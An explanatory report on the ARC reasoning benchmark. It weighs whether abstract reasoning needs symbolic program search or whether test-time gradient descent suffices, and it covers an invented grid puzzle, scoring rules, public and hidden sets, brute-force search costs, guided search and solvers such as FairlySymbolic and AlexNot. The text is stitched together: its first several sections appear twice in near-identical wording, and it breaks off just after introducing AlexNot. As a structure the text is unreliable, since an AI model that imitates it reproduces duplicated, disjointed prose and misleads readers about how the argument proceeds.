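# Does abstract reasoning need symbolic search, or is gradient descent at inference time enough?

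## The question, the puzzles and the terms

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own unstated rule, which a solver must infer from a few worked examples and apply to a new grid. François Chollet proposed ARC as a test of machine intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Researchers have since used it to argue over an old question, which is whether a machine needs to search through many rules written in explicit symbols to reason abstractly, or whether a neural network can do so by adjusting its internal numbers.

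Chollet's first suggestion, in the 2019 paper, was a solver that would combine hand-written grid operations into programs and search for one that reproduces the examples. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, worked in roughly this way, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes this as the dominant style of solver for the next three years. In November 2024, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported that a language model solved 53% of a published set, with no program search, when it was trained briefly on each puzzle before answering. The paper says its findings "challenge the assumption that symbolic components are strictly necessary" for problems of this kind.

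That sentence makes a stronger claim than the paper's abstract, where explicit symbolic search is "not the only path" to better abstract reasoning. A system that doesn't search through symbolic rules can still contain symbolic components, such as hand-written code that rotates grids or generates practice puzzles. In revising the paper, the group removed both statements from the abstract and introduction and kept the plainer claim that this kind of training greatly improves learning from a few examples. The stronger claim is still more useful to test because it is specific enough to be shown wrong.

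### What a puzzle asks

An ARC grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which the data files record as the digits 0 to 9. A puzzle consists of demonstration pairs (an input grid and the output grid that the rule makes of it) and one or more test inputs, whose outputs the solver must supply. The file format of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, allows two to ten demonstration pairs, and three is typical. The following puzzle is an invented one, smaller and easier than most in the collection:

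```
          Demo 1      Demo 2      Demo 3      Test

Input     1 0 0       1 1 0       2 0 1       0 1 2
          1 3 0       0 3 0       0 1 0       4 1 0
          1 0 0       0 0 4       3 0 0       0 0 3

Output    0 0 2       0 2 2       2 0 2       ? ? ?
          0 3 2       0 3 0       0 2 0       ? ? ?
          0 0 2       4 0 0       0 0 3       ? ? ?
```

The rule is "mirror the grid left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2", so the rows of the missing output, from top to bottom, are 2 2 0, 0 2 4 and 3 0 0.

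No single demonstration is enough to determine this rule. Demo 1 fits a half-turn of the grid as well as a mirroring, since its top and bottom rows are the same. Demo 2 rules out the half-turn, because the row with two coloured cells side by side stays on top. But demos 1 and 2 together still fit a rule that swaps colours 1 and 2. Demo 3 rules out the swap, because a 2 in its input remains a 2. The order of the two steps makes no difference, so "recolour, then mirror" describes the same rule.

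Scoring is by exact match. A solver that gets eight of the nine cells right scores zero, and it must also get the size of the output grid right. Chollet's original rules allowed three tries per test input. The current standard, usually called pass@2, allows two, and a test grid counts as solved if either try is exactly right. A solver that had narrowed the puzzle above to "recolour" or "swap" could therefore submit both answers and get full marks without deciding between them. Some puzzles have several test inputs, and Akyürek and colleagues counted these as solved only when every output was right.

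Human scores on ARC depend on who is tested and how the score is calculated. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the original collection, while Akyürek and colleagues use an average of 60.2%, from the published evaluation puzzles, as their human baseline. For the second version of the benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept those that at least two of them solved. Humans solve 100% of the benchmark in the sense that at least two people solved each puzzle, but in the same trials people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. A machine that "matches average human performance" on ARC may therefore do much worse than a capable person who is trying.

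### Three versions and three kinds of set

The benchmark has three versions. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of static grid puzzles that mostly need a single transformation. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that current models come close to solving all of it. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes several rules interact (for example, crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured shapes, and fit each into the hole with the same outline). Its designers also tried to exclude puzzles that brute-force program search can solve. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static grids with turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, and scores a player by how few actions it needs compared with people.

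A score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 means little unless the reader knows which set of puzzles it came from. The public puzzles are on the internet with their answers, while the private puzzles are used only in the contest, where entries run without internet access. The semi-private puzzles are for testing large commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. The organisers have to send the puzzles to those servers, so the puzzles might leak. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 private puzzles and, since mid-2024, 100 semi-private puzzles.

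Scores on these sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that on ARC-AGI-1, the program-search solver that won in 2020 got 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one, while a later solver by Ryan Greenblatt, which has a language model write programs, got 42% and 43%. One therefore can't apply a standard discount to public scores. The public puzzles seem to be easier on the whole, and anyone can tune a system to puzzles they can see. The private set has a different weakness. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2 the organisers balanced the sets, and ARC Prize expects scores on them to differ by less than one percentage point as long as nobody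 has overfitted. Akyürek and colleagues got their 53% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, so it is weaker evidence than the same score on hidden puzzles would be.

### Why nobody should be able to prepare

The insistence on hidden puzzles follows from what Chollet thinks intelligence is. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he reckons that efficiency from three quantities. Priors are what the system has built in before it meets a task. Experience is what it gets to see of the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must then handle lie beyond what that experience covers. With its weightings left out, his formula credits a system, for each task it masters, with

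generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages the result over a range of tasks. Two systems with the same score can thus differ in intelligence: the one that started with less built-in knowledge and saw fewer examples comes out ahead. Chollet expresses the three quantities through the lengths of computer programs, but this is a measuring device and commits him to nothing about what goes on inside the system. *PotARCin* applies the definition to a single puzzle. The demonstration pairs are the experience, and the rule that the solver infers from them is the skill.

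On this view, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence that a machine can learn. A developer who knows the task in advance can raise the score by writing the necessary knowledge into the program or by feeding it enough examples, so the score reflects the developer's effort as much as the machine's ability to learn. Superhuman play at Go is the usual example. Chollet therefore made every puzzle different and hid the ones used for scoring from both developers and machines. He also limited the knowledge the puzzles require to what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist, things can be counted, a shape has an inside and an outside, and a figure can be symmetrical. Children have these notions by about the age of four, so nobody starts with much of an advantage.

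Hiding the puzzles is an imperfect remedy, because developers can still prepare for puzzles of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model can invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, have the solutions checked by machine and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles are so similar to the hidden ones that the model has little left to learn during the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects to the definition itself, warning that a benchmark so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. I don't think the dispute about methods can wait until that objection is settled, and it doesn't need to if "abstract reasoning" means only inferring an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples.

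## The question, the puzzles and the terms

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle follows its own unstated rule, which a solver must infer from a few worked examples and apply to a new grid. François Chollet proposed ARC as a test of machine intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Researchers have since used it to argue over the old question of whether a machine needs to search through many explicit symbolic rules to reason abstractly, or whether a neural network can do the same work by adjusting its internal numbers.

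Chollet's first suggestion was search. His 2019 paper sketched a solver that would combine hand-written grid operations into programs and look for one that reproduces the examples. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, worked in roughly this way, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes this as the dominant style of solver for the next three years. In November 2024, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* that a language model that trained briefly on each puzzle before answering it solved 53% of a published set without program search. They wrote that their findings "challenge the assumption that symbolic components are strictly necessary" for problems of this kind.

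That sentence makes a stronger claim than the same paper's abstract, which states only that explicit symbolic search is "not the only path" to better abstract reasoning. A system that doesn't search through symbolic rules can still contain symbolic components, such as hand-written code that rotates grids or generates practice puzzles. The revised version of the paper drops both statements from the abstract and introduction and keeps a plainer claim, that this kind of training greatly improves learning from a few examples. The stronger statement is still the more useful one to test, because it is definite enough that evidence could disprove it.

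### What a puzzle asks

An ARC grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which the data files record as the digits 0 to 9. A puzzle consists of demonstration pairs (an input grid and the output grid that the rule makes of it) and one or more test inputs, whose outputs the solver must supply. The file format of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, allows two to ten demonstration pairs, and three is typical. The following puzzle is an invented one, smaller and easier than most in the collection:

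```
          Demo 1      Demo 2      Demo 3      Test

Input     1 0 0       1 1 0       2 0 1       0 1 2
          1 3 0       0 3 0       0 1 0       4 1 0
          1 0 0       0 0 4       3 0 0       0 0 3

Output    0 0 2       0 2 2       2 0 2       ? ? ?
          0 3 2       0 3 0       0 2 0       ? ? ?
          0 0 2       4 0 0       0 0 3       ? ? ?
```

The rule is "mirror the grid left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2", so the missing output has 2 2 0 in the top row, 0 2 4 in the middle row and 3 0 0 in the bottom row.

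No single demonstration determines this rule. Demo 1 fits a half-turn of the grid as well as a mirroring, because its top and bottom rows are the same. Demo 2 rules out the half-turn, because the row with two 1s stays on top. Demos 1 and 2 together still fit a rule that swaps colours 1 and 2. Demo 3 rules out the swap, because a 2 in its input remains a 2. The two steps can be done in either order, so "recolour, then mirror" describes the same rule.

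Scoring is by exact match. A solver that gets eight of the nine cells right scores zero, and it must also get the size of the output grid right. Chollet's original rules allowed three tries per test input. The present standard, usually called pass@2, allows two, and a test grid counts as solved if either try is exactly right. A solver that had narrowed the puzzle above to "recolour" or "swap" could therefore submit both answers and score in full without deciding between them. Some puzzles have several test inputs, and Akyürek and colleagues counted such a puzzle as solved only when every output was right.

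How well people do depends on who takes the test. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original collection scored 97% and 98%, while the average human score that Akyürek and colleagues use for comparison, on the published evaluation puzzles, is 60.2%. For the second version of the benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept the puzzles that at least two of them solved. Humans solve 100% of the benchmark in that sense, though individual attempts often failed. A machine that matches "average human performance" on ARC may therefore score well below a capable person who is trying.

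### Three versions and three kinds of set

The benchmark now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of static grid puzzles, most of which need a single transformation. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that current models come close to solving all of it. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes several rules interact. For example, a solver may have to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole with the same outline. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 also tried to exclude puzzles that brute-force program search could solve. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. It scores players by how few actions they need compared with people.

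Scores on the two static versions are hard to interpret without knowing which set of puzzles was used. The public puzzles and their answers are on the internet. The private puzzles stay inside the contest, where entries run without internet access. The organisers keep a separate semi-private set for testing large commercial models, because these run on their owners' servers and puzzles sent there might leak. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 private puzzles and, since mid-2024, 100 semi-private ones.

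A solver's scores on different sets can differ widely. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that on ARC-AGI-1 the program-search solver that won in 2020 scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private set. A later solver by Ryan Greenblatt, which has a language model write programs, scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. No fixed adjustment will therefore convert a public score into a hidden one. The public puzzles seem to be easier overall, and anyone can tune a system to puzzles they can see. The private set is also imperfect, because every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2 the organisers balanced the sets, and ARC Prize expects scores on them to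 differ by less than one percentage point as long as nobody has overfitted. The 53% reported by Akyürek and colleagues is a score on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, so it is weaker evidence than the same score on hidden puzzles would be.

### Why nobody should be able to prepare

The insistence on hidden puzzles follows from what Chollet thinks intelligence is. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he reckons that efficiency from three quantities. Priors are what the system has built in before it meets a task. Experience is what it gets to see of the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must then handle lie beyond what that experience covers. With its weightings left out, his formula credits a system, for each task it masters, with

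generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages the result over a range of tasks. Two systems with the same score can thus differ in intelligence: the one that started with less built-in knowledge and saw fewer examples comes out ahead. Chollet expresses the three quantities through the lengths of computer programs, but this is a measuring device and commits him to nothing about what goes on inside the system. *PotARCin* applies the definition to a single puzzle: the demonstration pairs are the experience, and the rule that the solver infers from them is the skill.

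On this view, a high score on a familiar task proves little, because a developer who knows the task in advance can write the necessary knowledge into the program or feed it enough examples to do well. The score then reflects the developer's effort as much as the machine's ability to learn. Superhuman play at Go is the usual example. Chollet therefore made every puzzle different and hid the ones used for scoring from both developers and machines. He also limited the knowledge a puzzle may require to what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist, things come in countable numbers, and a closed shape has an inside and an outside. Children typically have these notions before the age of four.

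Hiding the test puzzles is an imperfect remedy, because developers can still train a model on puzzles of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model can invent and solve new ARC-style puzzles, have its solutions checked by machine, and then be trained on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles can become so similar to the hidden ones that the model has little left to learn during the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects to the definition itself, warning that a benchmark so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. The dispute about methods can be examined without settling this objection if "abstract reasoning" is taken to mean only inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

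### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Akyürek and colleagues worked with language models of one to eight billion weights. Such a model takes in a puzzle as a string of digits and outputs, cell by cell, a probability for each possible colour. The correct colour for the top right cell of demo 1's output is 2. If the network gives 2 a probability of 0.10, the usual measure of error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 2.3. The error would be about 1.9 at a probability of 0.15 and zero at a probability of 1.

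Training means changing the weights so that errors like this one shrink, and gradient descent is the standard way to do it. For every weight, calculus yields the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew slightly. Together these rates form the gradient. Each step then moves every weight a little way against its own rate:

new weight = old weight − step size × rate

Training repeats this over a very large number of examples. Inference means running the trained network on a new input to get its answer. The weights normally stay fixed after training. The network can still use examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but those examples don't change the weights.

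Test-time training combines the two phases. The solver makes a small set of exercises from the test puzzle, runs some steps of gradient descent on them, answers with the altered weights, and then discards those weights. In the example, one exercise would be to predict the output of demo 3 from its input and demos 1 and 2. Gradient descent would adjust the weights to bring the network's prediction closer to the known output.

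### Symbols, search and gradient steps

A symbolic method represents the rule as an explicit structure that people can read, take apart and reuse. For the example, this might be the program `recolour(mirror(grid), 1, 2)`. A network that has just trained on the puzzle may produce the same output grid, but whatever it has learned of the rule is spread across its weights, with no separate part that does the mirroring. Two related terms are induction, where the solver states a rule and then applies it, and transduction, where it predicts the output grid directly.

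Explicit search means generating distinct candidates, testing or ranking them, and choosing one. Program search combines explicit search with a symbolic method. The candidates are programs, and the test is whether a program turns every demonstration input into the right output. For example, a program for "half-turn, then recolour" would pass demo 1 but fail demo 2.

Each of the three ingredients can occur alone. A person who sees the rule, types the two-step program and runs it has used a symbolic method, with no machine search and no training. A network that proposes forty output grids and submits the two that turn up most often has searched explicitly, but its candidates are grids with no rule attached. CompressARC, a solver by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a very small network from scratch on one puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), it relies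 solely on gradient descent.

In this report, "search" means comparing separate alternatives and picking one. Gradient descent is not search in this sense, because it adjusts a single set of weights. Chollet and colleagues draw much the same line in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, where test-time search and test-time gradient descent appear as different routes to adaptation. In a broader sense, gradient descent is also a search, through the space of possible weights, and the trained weights are a program. Chollet and colleagues come close to this usage in their report on the 2025 contest, where they describe the weights after test-time training as a solver program for the task and the training as program refinement. The broader usage shows what the methods have in common, but if every adjustment counts as search and every network as a program, "symbolic search is necessary" becomes true by definition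 and no experiment could test it.

### Three claims

The debate mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that symbolic search is necessary for abstract reasoning. Akyürek and colleagues set out to challenge this claim. In principle, one system that solves unfamiliar puzzles with no explicit rule and no search over rules would refute it. In practice, people will argue about whether a given system qualifies. The puzzles have to be new to the system, so scores on hidden sets are better evidence. People may also dispute a system whose solver uses no symbolic search but whose training data came from hand-written programs. If a network solves a fifth of ARC-AGI-1, it shows that this fifth does not need symbolic search, but a defender of the claim can still argue that puzzles with several interacting rules do. Repeated failure by neural systems would make the claim more plausible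 but would never prove it.

The second claim is that gradient descent at inference time is sufficient. A class of puzzles would count against this claim if people and some other method could solve them, but systems that rely on gradient descent at inference kept failing even with generous training and computation. If a system's score collapses when its developers remove the hand-written transformations or the vote among candidate answers, then gradient descent was not sufficient in that system, though it may be in another. The claim also needs to specify the network's starting point, because gradient steps on three demonstration pairs affect a network that has already seen thousands of similar puzzles very differently from one with random weights.

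These two claims cannot both be true, but they can both be false. If a method that uses neither symbolic search nor gradient descent at inference solves the puzzles, then symbolic search is not necessary, and the success is no evidence that gradient descent at inference is enough. This is easy to miss when the dispute is framed as a choice between symbols and gradients.

The third claim is that one of the methods is more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same level with less data or less computation. To refute it, someone has to run both on the same hidden puzzles and show that the method said to be more efficient needs as much or more. The comparison is difficult because a method can need less data but more computation. A program search may need no training examples, but its hand-written operations are priors in Chollet's sense, and it may run through millions of candidates for each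 puzzle. A pretrained network may need little computation to answer, but only after long and computationally intensive training. Chollet's formula does not include computation, although the contest organisers treat cost as part of the result, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) points out.

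## Searching for programs built from hand-written operations

In the program search that dominated the early ARC contests, a person first writes a set of operations on grids. For the small puzzle in the previous section, suppose the set has exactly 100 operations. Seven turn or flip the grid. Ninety recolour it, one for every pairing of an old colour with a different new one. Of the other three, one crops the grid to its coloured cells, one keeps only the largest shape, and one makes every coloured cell fall to the bottom. Each operation takes a grid and returns a grid, so a program is a list of operations to carry out in order.

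The solver first runs each program of length one on the input of demo 1 and compares the result with the known output. None of the 100 matches, because the rule needs both a movement and a change of colour. Of the 10,000 programs of length two, four reproduce demo 1. They combine "recolour 1 as 2" with either the left-to-right mirroring or the half-turn, in either order. The two with the half-turn fail on demo 2. The two with the mirroring reproduce demos 2 and 3 as well, and since they express the same rule with the operations in a different order, they give the same grid for the test input. The solver submits that grid and stops.

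Stopping at the shortest program that fits saves time, but it also affects which rule the solver finds. Without demo 3, "mirror, then swap colours 1 and 2" would also fit the demonstrations. The solver could build the swap from three recolourings using a spare colour (1 to 9, 2 to 1, 9 to 2), which makes a program of length four with the mirroring. A solver that tries shorter programs first would stop at the correct program before reaching this one, so it would get the right answer from two demonstrations.

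This preference depends on the vocabulary. If the hand-written operations had included colour swaps instead of recolourings, the shortest program to fit demos 1 and 2 would have been wrong, and no combination of flips and swaps would have fit all three demos.

### Ten billion programs

Each added step multiplies the number of programs by 100. There are a million programs of length three, 100 million of length four and ten billion of length five. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say in *ARC Prize 2024* that this combinatorial explosion is why brute-force search alone cannot reach complex programs. The contest they report on allowed 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes each. A machine that tested a million programs a second would finish length four in under two minutes but cover only about 3% of length five in the time left. Length six would take nearly 12 days for a single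 puzzle.

A larger vocabulary of operations makes programs shorter, since one operation can replace several. It also adds more possible programs of each length for the search to consider. Going from 100 operations to 200 multiplies the number of five-step programs by 32.

Solvers therefore try to avoid running most of the programs. Many are duplicates. The 49 ways of combining two flips or turns produce only eight different results, so a solver can store the grids it has already made and drop any program that leads to one of them again. Solvers can also use the demonstrations to rule out programs before running them. In the small puzzle, the output of demo 1 contains a 2 and its input does not. Only nine of the 100 operations can create a 2, and a program must include at least one of them, which leaves 1,719 of the 10,000 two-step programs to run.

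A solver can also search from both ends, going two steps forward from the input and two steps back from the output, and look for a grid that both searches reach. For a four-step program, this takes about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. It works only for steps that the solver can reverse. The solver can't reverse "recolour 1 as 2", for example, because the new 2s look the same as any that were already there.

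The solver can shrink the search more drastically by extending only the programs that come close to the right output. It may then miss a correct program whose first steps produce something far from the target.

### From the 2020 winner to vocabularies that grow

The 2020 winner was Johan Wind, who competed under the name icecuber on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. His solver relied entirely on brute force and solved 20% of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that no deep-learning entry in that contest scored above 1%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers simply prompted it for answers.

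The method could solve more than that 20%. All the 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the private set, and a later brute-force entry by Agnis Liukis reached 40% by itself.

In the years after 2020, progress came mainly from better sets of operations. Chollet and colleagues single out Michael Hodel's set, which improved the performance of program search. Hodel also released Re-ARC, code that generates unlimited new examples of each of the 400 public training puzzles. Developers of neural solvers later trained their networks on such examples.

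A system can also extend its own vocabulary. DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, solves tasks with the operations it has, then finds pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them as new operations. If it had solved several puzzles by mirroring and then recolouring 1 as 2, that pair could become a single step. This can make the search much smaller. Adding two such pairs to a vocabulary of 100 operations would shorten a five-step program that contains both to three steps. There are about 1.06 million three-step programs built from 102 operations, compared with 10 billion five-step programs built from the original 100.

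DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which operations a task is likely to need. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) cites an adaptation to ARC-AGI-1 in which a learned model guides the enumeration of programs in this way. The difficulty is getting started, because the system must solve some puzzles with its original operations before it has anything to reuse.

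### The case for necessity

The argument that abstract reasoning needs this kind of search rests on the puzzles' rules, which are made of parts that recombine and which hold exactly. A method that is nearly right about each cell does badly under exact scoring. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each cell right, and its errors are independent, it completes a 900-cell grid correctly only 41% of the time. A program that contains the right rule avoids these errors because it applies the same operation to every cell.

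Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) argue in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* that human thought is compositional and has no limit in principle on what it can express. They conclude that an efficient general intelligence should have representations as expressive as programs and be able to search among programs for one that achieves its goals. They read a theoretical result as showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are no more expressive than finite-state machines. Such machines cannot check whether brackets balance when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep.

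The bracket problem matters less for ARC because it arises with inputs of unlimited size, and an ARC grid has at most 900 cells. Hanley and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit may not apply to language models with more elaborate ways of generating an answer. They propose a way to encode a programming language in vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks process. If this works as they hope, a system could have program-like structure without storing its programs outside the network.

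Another advantage of programs is that a solver can check them against the demonstrations. A perfect fit is good evidence that a short program is correct, but weaker evidence for a long one, because ten billion long candidates will include more accidental fits than 10,000 short ones. Developers can also test a network on a withheld demonstration, but a network that passes may still treat the test input differently, whereas a program applies the same steps to every grid.

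The remaining premise is that fitting a smooth function works badly with three examples, because countless settings of a network's weights reproduce the three demonstrations but give different outputs for a fourth grid. Results up to 2024 support this. Besides the near-zero scores of 2020, Chollet and colleagues report that no solver that predicted output grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. They explain that such networks relate a new situation to ones seen in training, and neither adapt nor recombine their knowledge during the test. If that explanation is right, the fixed weights are at fault, and a network whose weights change during the test might overcome the problem without symbols.

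The three premises give good reasons to expect program search to do well and fixed networks to do badly, but they don't show that symbolic search is necessary. That conclusion also requires that no other procedure can arrive at exact, compositional rules.

### Letting a network guide the search

When Chollet released ARC, he himself suggested that deep learning could guide a discrete program search, and he described the approach in detail in a talk in November 2020. The network would estimate which operations look promising, and the search would test them exactly. If the network narrowed 100 operations to five at each step, the search would have 3,125 five-step programs to test instead of ten billion. But the network might discard the right operation. If it kept the right one 90% of the time at each step, it would preserve a five-step solution only 59% of the time.

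In January 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that program search guided by deep learning, including the use of programs written by language models, had not decisively beaten brute-force search over hand-written operations. Both scored in the 40% range with comparable amounts of computation. The researchers expected guided search to pull ahead, particularly if someone trained a specialist network to choose each branch.

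Hanley and colleagues suspect that guided search is not yet much better than training a network for longer. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) provides slight support for this view. It describes an attempt to guide an evolutionary search by training a network to score candidate grids. The scoring worked less well than its developers had hoped, and the network they had built only to supply candidates became the main result.

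Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had more success with a looser combination. Their system first separates each grid into objects. A language model then proposes which of 22 fixed transformation patterns apply, and the system keeps the proposals that pass its checks and recur across the demonstrations. If these form a complete program, the system can run it. Otherwise it passes them as hints to a language model, which predicts the output grid.

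On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the hints raised the score from 15.0% to 20.5% when the model gave a single answer, and from 17.5% to 24.4% when the system voted among several answers. Das and colleagues caution that the comparison does not fully control for computation. The result is still decent evidence that explicit structure helps, but weak evidence that it is necessary, since the language model solved about one puzzle in seven without hints.

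### Who supplies the abstraction

An old objection to program search is that the designer does the hard part by choosing the operations. The small puzzle takes two steps only because the designer made mirroring a grid a single step. In Chollet's terms, such operations are priors, and a solver that scores well because of them has shown little ability to acquire new skills.

Favole and colleagues' solver, FairlySymbolic, is an unusually good test of this objection because they recorded what happened when they added operations. It has no neural component. Each candidate solution has three parts that evolve together. A parser divides the grid into objects and records how they are related. A program of at most five rules then selects objects and acts on them, and a projector draws the result as a grid. For one puzzle, the solver found a program with two rules. The first slides everything except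 the largest object towards the largest until something blocks the way, and the second then turns everything grey.

Evolving the parser matters because a program's length depends on what counts as an object. Moving a shape takes one step if the parser treats the shape as a unit, but many if it treats each cell separately.

The solver keeps a population of 40 candidates. In each generation it retains the best and produces others by altering or recombining promising ones. Almost all candidates are wrong, so it needs a measure of how wrong they are. For an imperfect output grid the error *d* is

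*d* = *d*ₒ + 0.3 *d*ₚ, where *d*ₒ = min(1, (*d*ₙ + 2*d*ₘ + *d*꜀ + *d*ₛ + 0.5*d*ᵦ) ÷ 5.5)

Here *d*ₚ measures the mismatched cells. The other terms compare the objects in the output with those in the right answer: their number (*d*ₙ), how well they overlap (*d*ₘ), their colours (*d*꜀), their shapes (*d*ₛ), and their position and size (*d*ᵦ). A correct shape drawn one cell out of place therefore earns credit that it would mostly lose if the score counted only wrong cells.

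With two minutes per puzzle, the solver got 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles right using this measure. It got 153 when the measure counted only demonstrations reproduced exactly, and 107 when the solver generated programs at random instead of evolving them. The score therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the vocabulary of operations.

FairlySymbolic also uses the grid's symmetries. It flips the whole puzzle, searches for a program that solves the flipped version, and flips the answer back. If an answer different from its first attempt turns up often in these searches, it becomes the second attempt.

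Favole and colleagues solved 219 of the 400 training puzzles across all their runs, and 197 in their best single run. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, they solved 110 of 400, or 27.5%. Wind's simpler symbolic solver had scored 39% on the same set six years earlier, in 2020.

Adding operations improved Favole and colleagues' solver more than giving it extra search time. They used ConceptARC, a separate collection of 160 puzzles grouped by concepts such as counting and order, to find out which operations the solver lacked. Adding the missing operations raised its ConceptARC score from 36.9% to 99.4%. The finished solver has 55 types of action and a parser with 44 adjustable settings. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the additions raised the number solved from 73 to 110. Giving the finished solver more than four times as long to search raised that number only from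 103 to 110.

A defender of program search can reply that people also start with some knowledge. Chollet designed the puzzles around this core knowledge, and a set of hand-written operations for objects, numbers and symmetry may be a fair equivalent. Operations written for one collection of puzzles also helped on another, which partly supports this reply.

The additions did not help on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver got 3 of 120 puzzles right with or without them. Many of those puzzles define their own symbols. In one, a legend pairs colours with numbers of holes, and each grey shape must be given the colour that matches its number of holes. The vocabulary of FairlySymbolic has no direct way to represent and apply a legend, so the solver depends on a designer to foresee the need for one, while a person can work out what the legend is for without having seen such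 a puzzle before.

### More search, more false fits

When Favole and colleagues raised the search time for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle from 14 minutes to 64, they found programs that reproduced every demonstration for 10 public evaluation puzzles instead of 7, but the number solved stayed at 3. Search time was evidently not the main obstacle. Reproducing every demonstration was also weaker evidence that a program was correct than the argument for checking programs against demonstrations suggests.

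Its value depends on the program's length. The following figures are totals from three runs on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, with two minutes of search per puzzle. A program with no rules is a single operation on the whole grid, such as a rotation.

| Rules in the program | Puzzles fitted | Share of these also solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
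| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

Favole and colleagues warn against concluding that extra rules cause the failures, since harder puzzles may need longer programs. Either way, checking programs against the demonstrations becomes less reliable on puzzles with several interacting rules, where the case for symbolic search most depends on it. In one failure, the program drew lines from isolated cells towards other objects and reproduced all four demonstrations. Unlike the demonstrations, the test grid had extra cells in line with these. The program joined them up as well, an error that nothing in the demonstrations ruled out.

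The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 also raises a problem for the claim that symbolic search is necessary. If neural systems fail because they cannot compose explicit operations, symbolic solvers should lose less when puzzles combine more rules. But Vahdati and colleagues find that program-synthesis, hybrid and neural approaches all drop by roughly the same proportion, scoring two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2. FairlySymbolic fell from 27.5% to 2.5% on the public evaluation sets, a factor of 11. Part of that fall is due to the benchmark's designers trying to remove puzzles that brute-force search could solve. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that symbolic methods compose rules better than neural networks do, though it doesn't show that they do it worse.

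### AlexNot and its combination with a neural solver

AlexNot, a second purely symbolic solver from 2026, did much better on ARC-AGI-2 with far less computation. Case and Danger present it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle. The idea is that a good rule lets one describe the demonstrations briefly, with a short program and a list of any cells it gets wrong. A short program with a few errors can therefore beat a long one that fits perfectly. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search, so the objection about the designer's contribution applies to AlexNot too.

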